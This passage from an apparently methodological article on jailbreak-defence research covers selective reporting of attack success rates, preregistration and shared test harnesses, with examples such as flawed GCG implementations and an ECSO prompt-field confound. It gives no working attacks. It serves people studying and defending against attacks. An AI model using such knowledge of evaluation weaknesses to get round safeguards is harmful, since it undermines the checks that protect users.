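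Defence researchers have the same freedom. Suppose a developer tries a useless component in 20 combinations of template, threshold and judge, and tests each at the usual 5% significance level. Half of the false positives will suggest that the component helps and half that it harms. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one combination shows a significant benefit is

1 − 0.975²⁰ ≈ 40%

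The developer could then publish the exact template, threshold, judge and raw outputs for that combination, and every figure would be correct. In practice the combinations would share many requests and so would not be independent, which usually lowers the chance below 40% but leaves it well above 2.5%.

Maple and colleagues recommend listing the ASR for every setting tried, along with the best ASR, the average, and the share of requests for which the attack succeeded under at least one setting. In the Mistral-7B test, that share was 100%. The list takes little extra work because the runs already exist, and a defence paper could publish the same kind of list for its templates and thresholds.

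Readers still have to trust that the list is complete. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş state that they report every run, including those that complicate their argument, but outsiders cannot verify this. Zhang and colleagues' inventory leaves out withdrawn and superseded runs. Excluding faulty runs is reasonable, but the inventory therefore cannot give the total number of attempts.

### Preregistration

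Researchers preregister a study by recording their predictions and planned analysis, ideally with a public timestamp, before they collect the data. This limits their freedom to pick a favourable setting afterwards and keeps failed predictions on the record, such as Zhang and colleagues' expectation that ECSO's harm check would account for most of its inflation. Zhang and colleagues took a similar precaution when they repeated their comparison of three defences. Before collecting the new data, they chose to compare the gap between the ASR with the encoded text and the ASR with the plain request, because the ASRs themselves would also have reflected any drift in the models. Eleven of the twelve gaps changed by 10 points or less, and they had to keep the twelfth, which changed by more, in the results.

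A registered plan can contain the same error as an unregistered one. If the researchers had registered a test of ECSO before noticing the problem with the prompt field, they would have planned to give ECSO the plain request, and the results would have confirmed a benefit that mostly disappears when ECSO is given the encoded text instead. Preregistration also suits exploratory work poorly, because researchers often discover confounds by following up odd results, and a plan written beforehand cannot specify those checks.

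A reasonable compromise is to explore freely and then register one confirmatory test on new data. Zhang and colleagues did this for the guard's share of refusals, and Bounite and Iklassov did something similar when they fixed their analysis before testing the sandwich defence with eight new tool orders. The confirmatory test requires a second round of data collection, which is practical for a prompt classifier but less so for an agent benchmark on which one comparison can take more than a day of GPU time.

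### Shared test harnesses

A test harness is the software that inserts requests into templates, runs the defence and sends the responses to a judge. If researchers test every defence in the same harness, the template, attacks and judge can stay the same across papers, and each new defence can be compared with an existing baseline. The harness must also keep hidden choices constant, such as the order of tools, or the old baseline will not match the new run.

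Many researchers write their own software anyway. According to Beyer and colleagues, shared toolkits are often inflexible, unreliable and hard to learn, and researchers get little academic credit for maintaining them. Moving existing methods into a common harness can also change them. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) rebuilt published attacks in such a harness. Its listed changes include fixing a sampling temperature at 0.5 instead of drawing a new value for each call, and replacing a helper model because the original provider was unavailable.

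Errors in a shared harness also affect everyone who uses it. Beyer and colleagues found that two widely used implementations of GCG often fail to exclude special tokens, the reserved markers that users cannot normally enter in a chat, so some of the attacks they find would not work in practice. This fault was much less serious than the single prompt field, and its effect can be small. In one test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the ASR was 78% with the faulty filter and 77% with a corrected one.

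A correction to a shared code harness reaches every later user but doesn't change published results, so a defence tested after the correction may have no matched baseline among them. Researchers therefore need to report the exact version of the harness they used, and its maintainers need to rerun the standard baselines whenever they change a template, a judge or the text that a defence receives.
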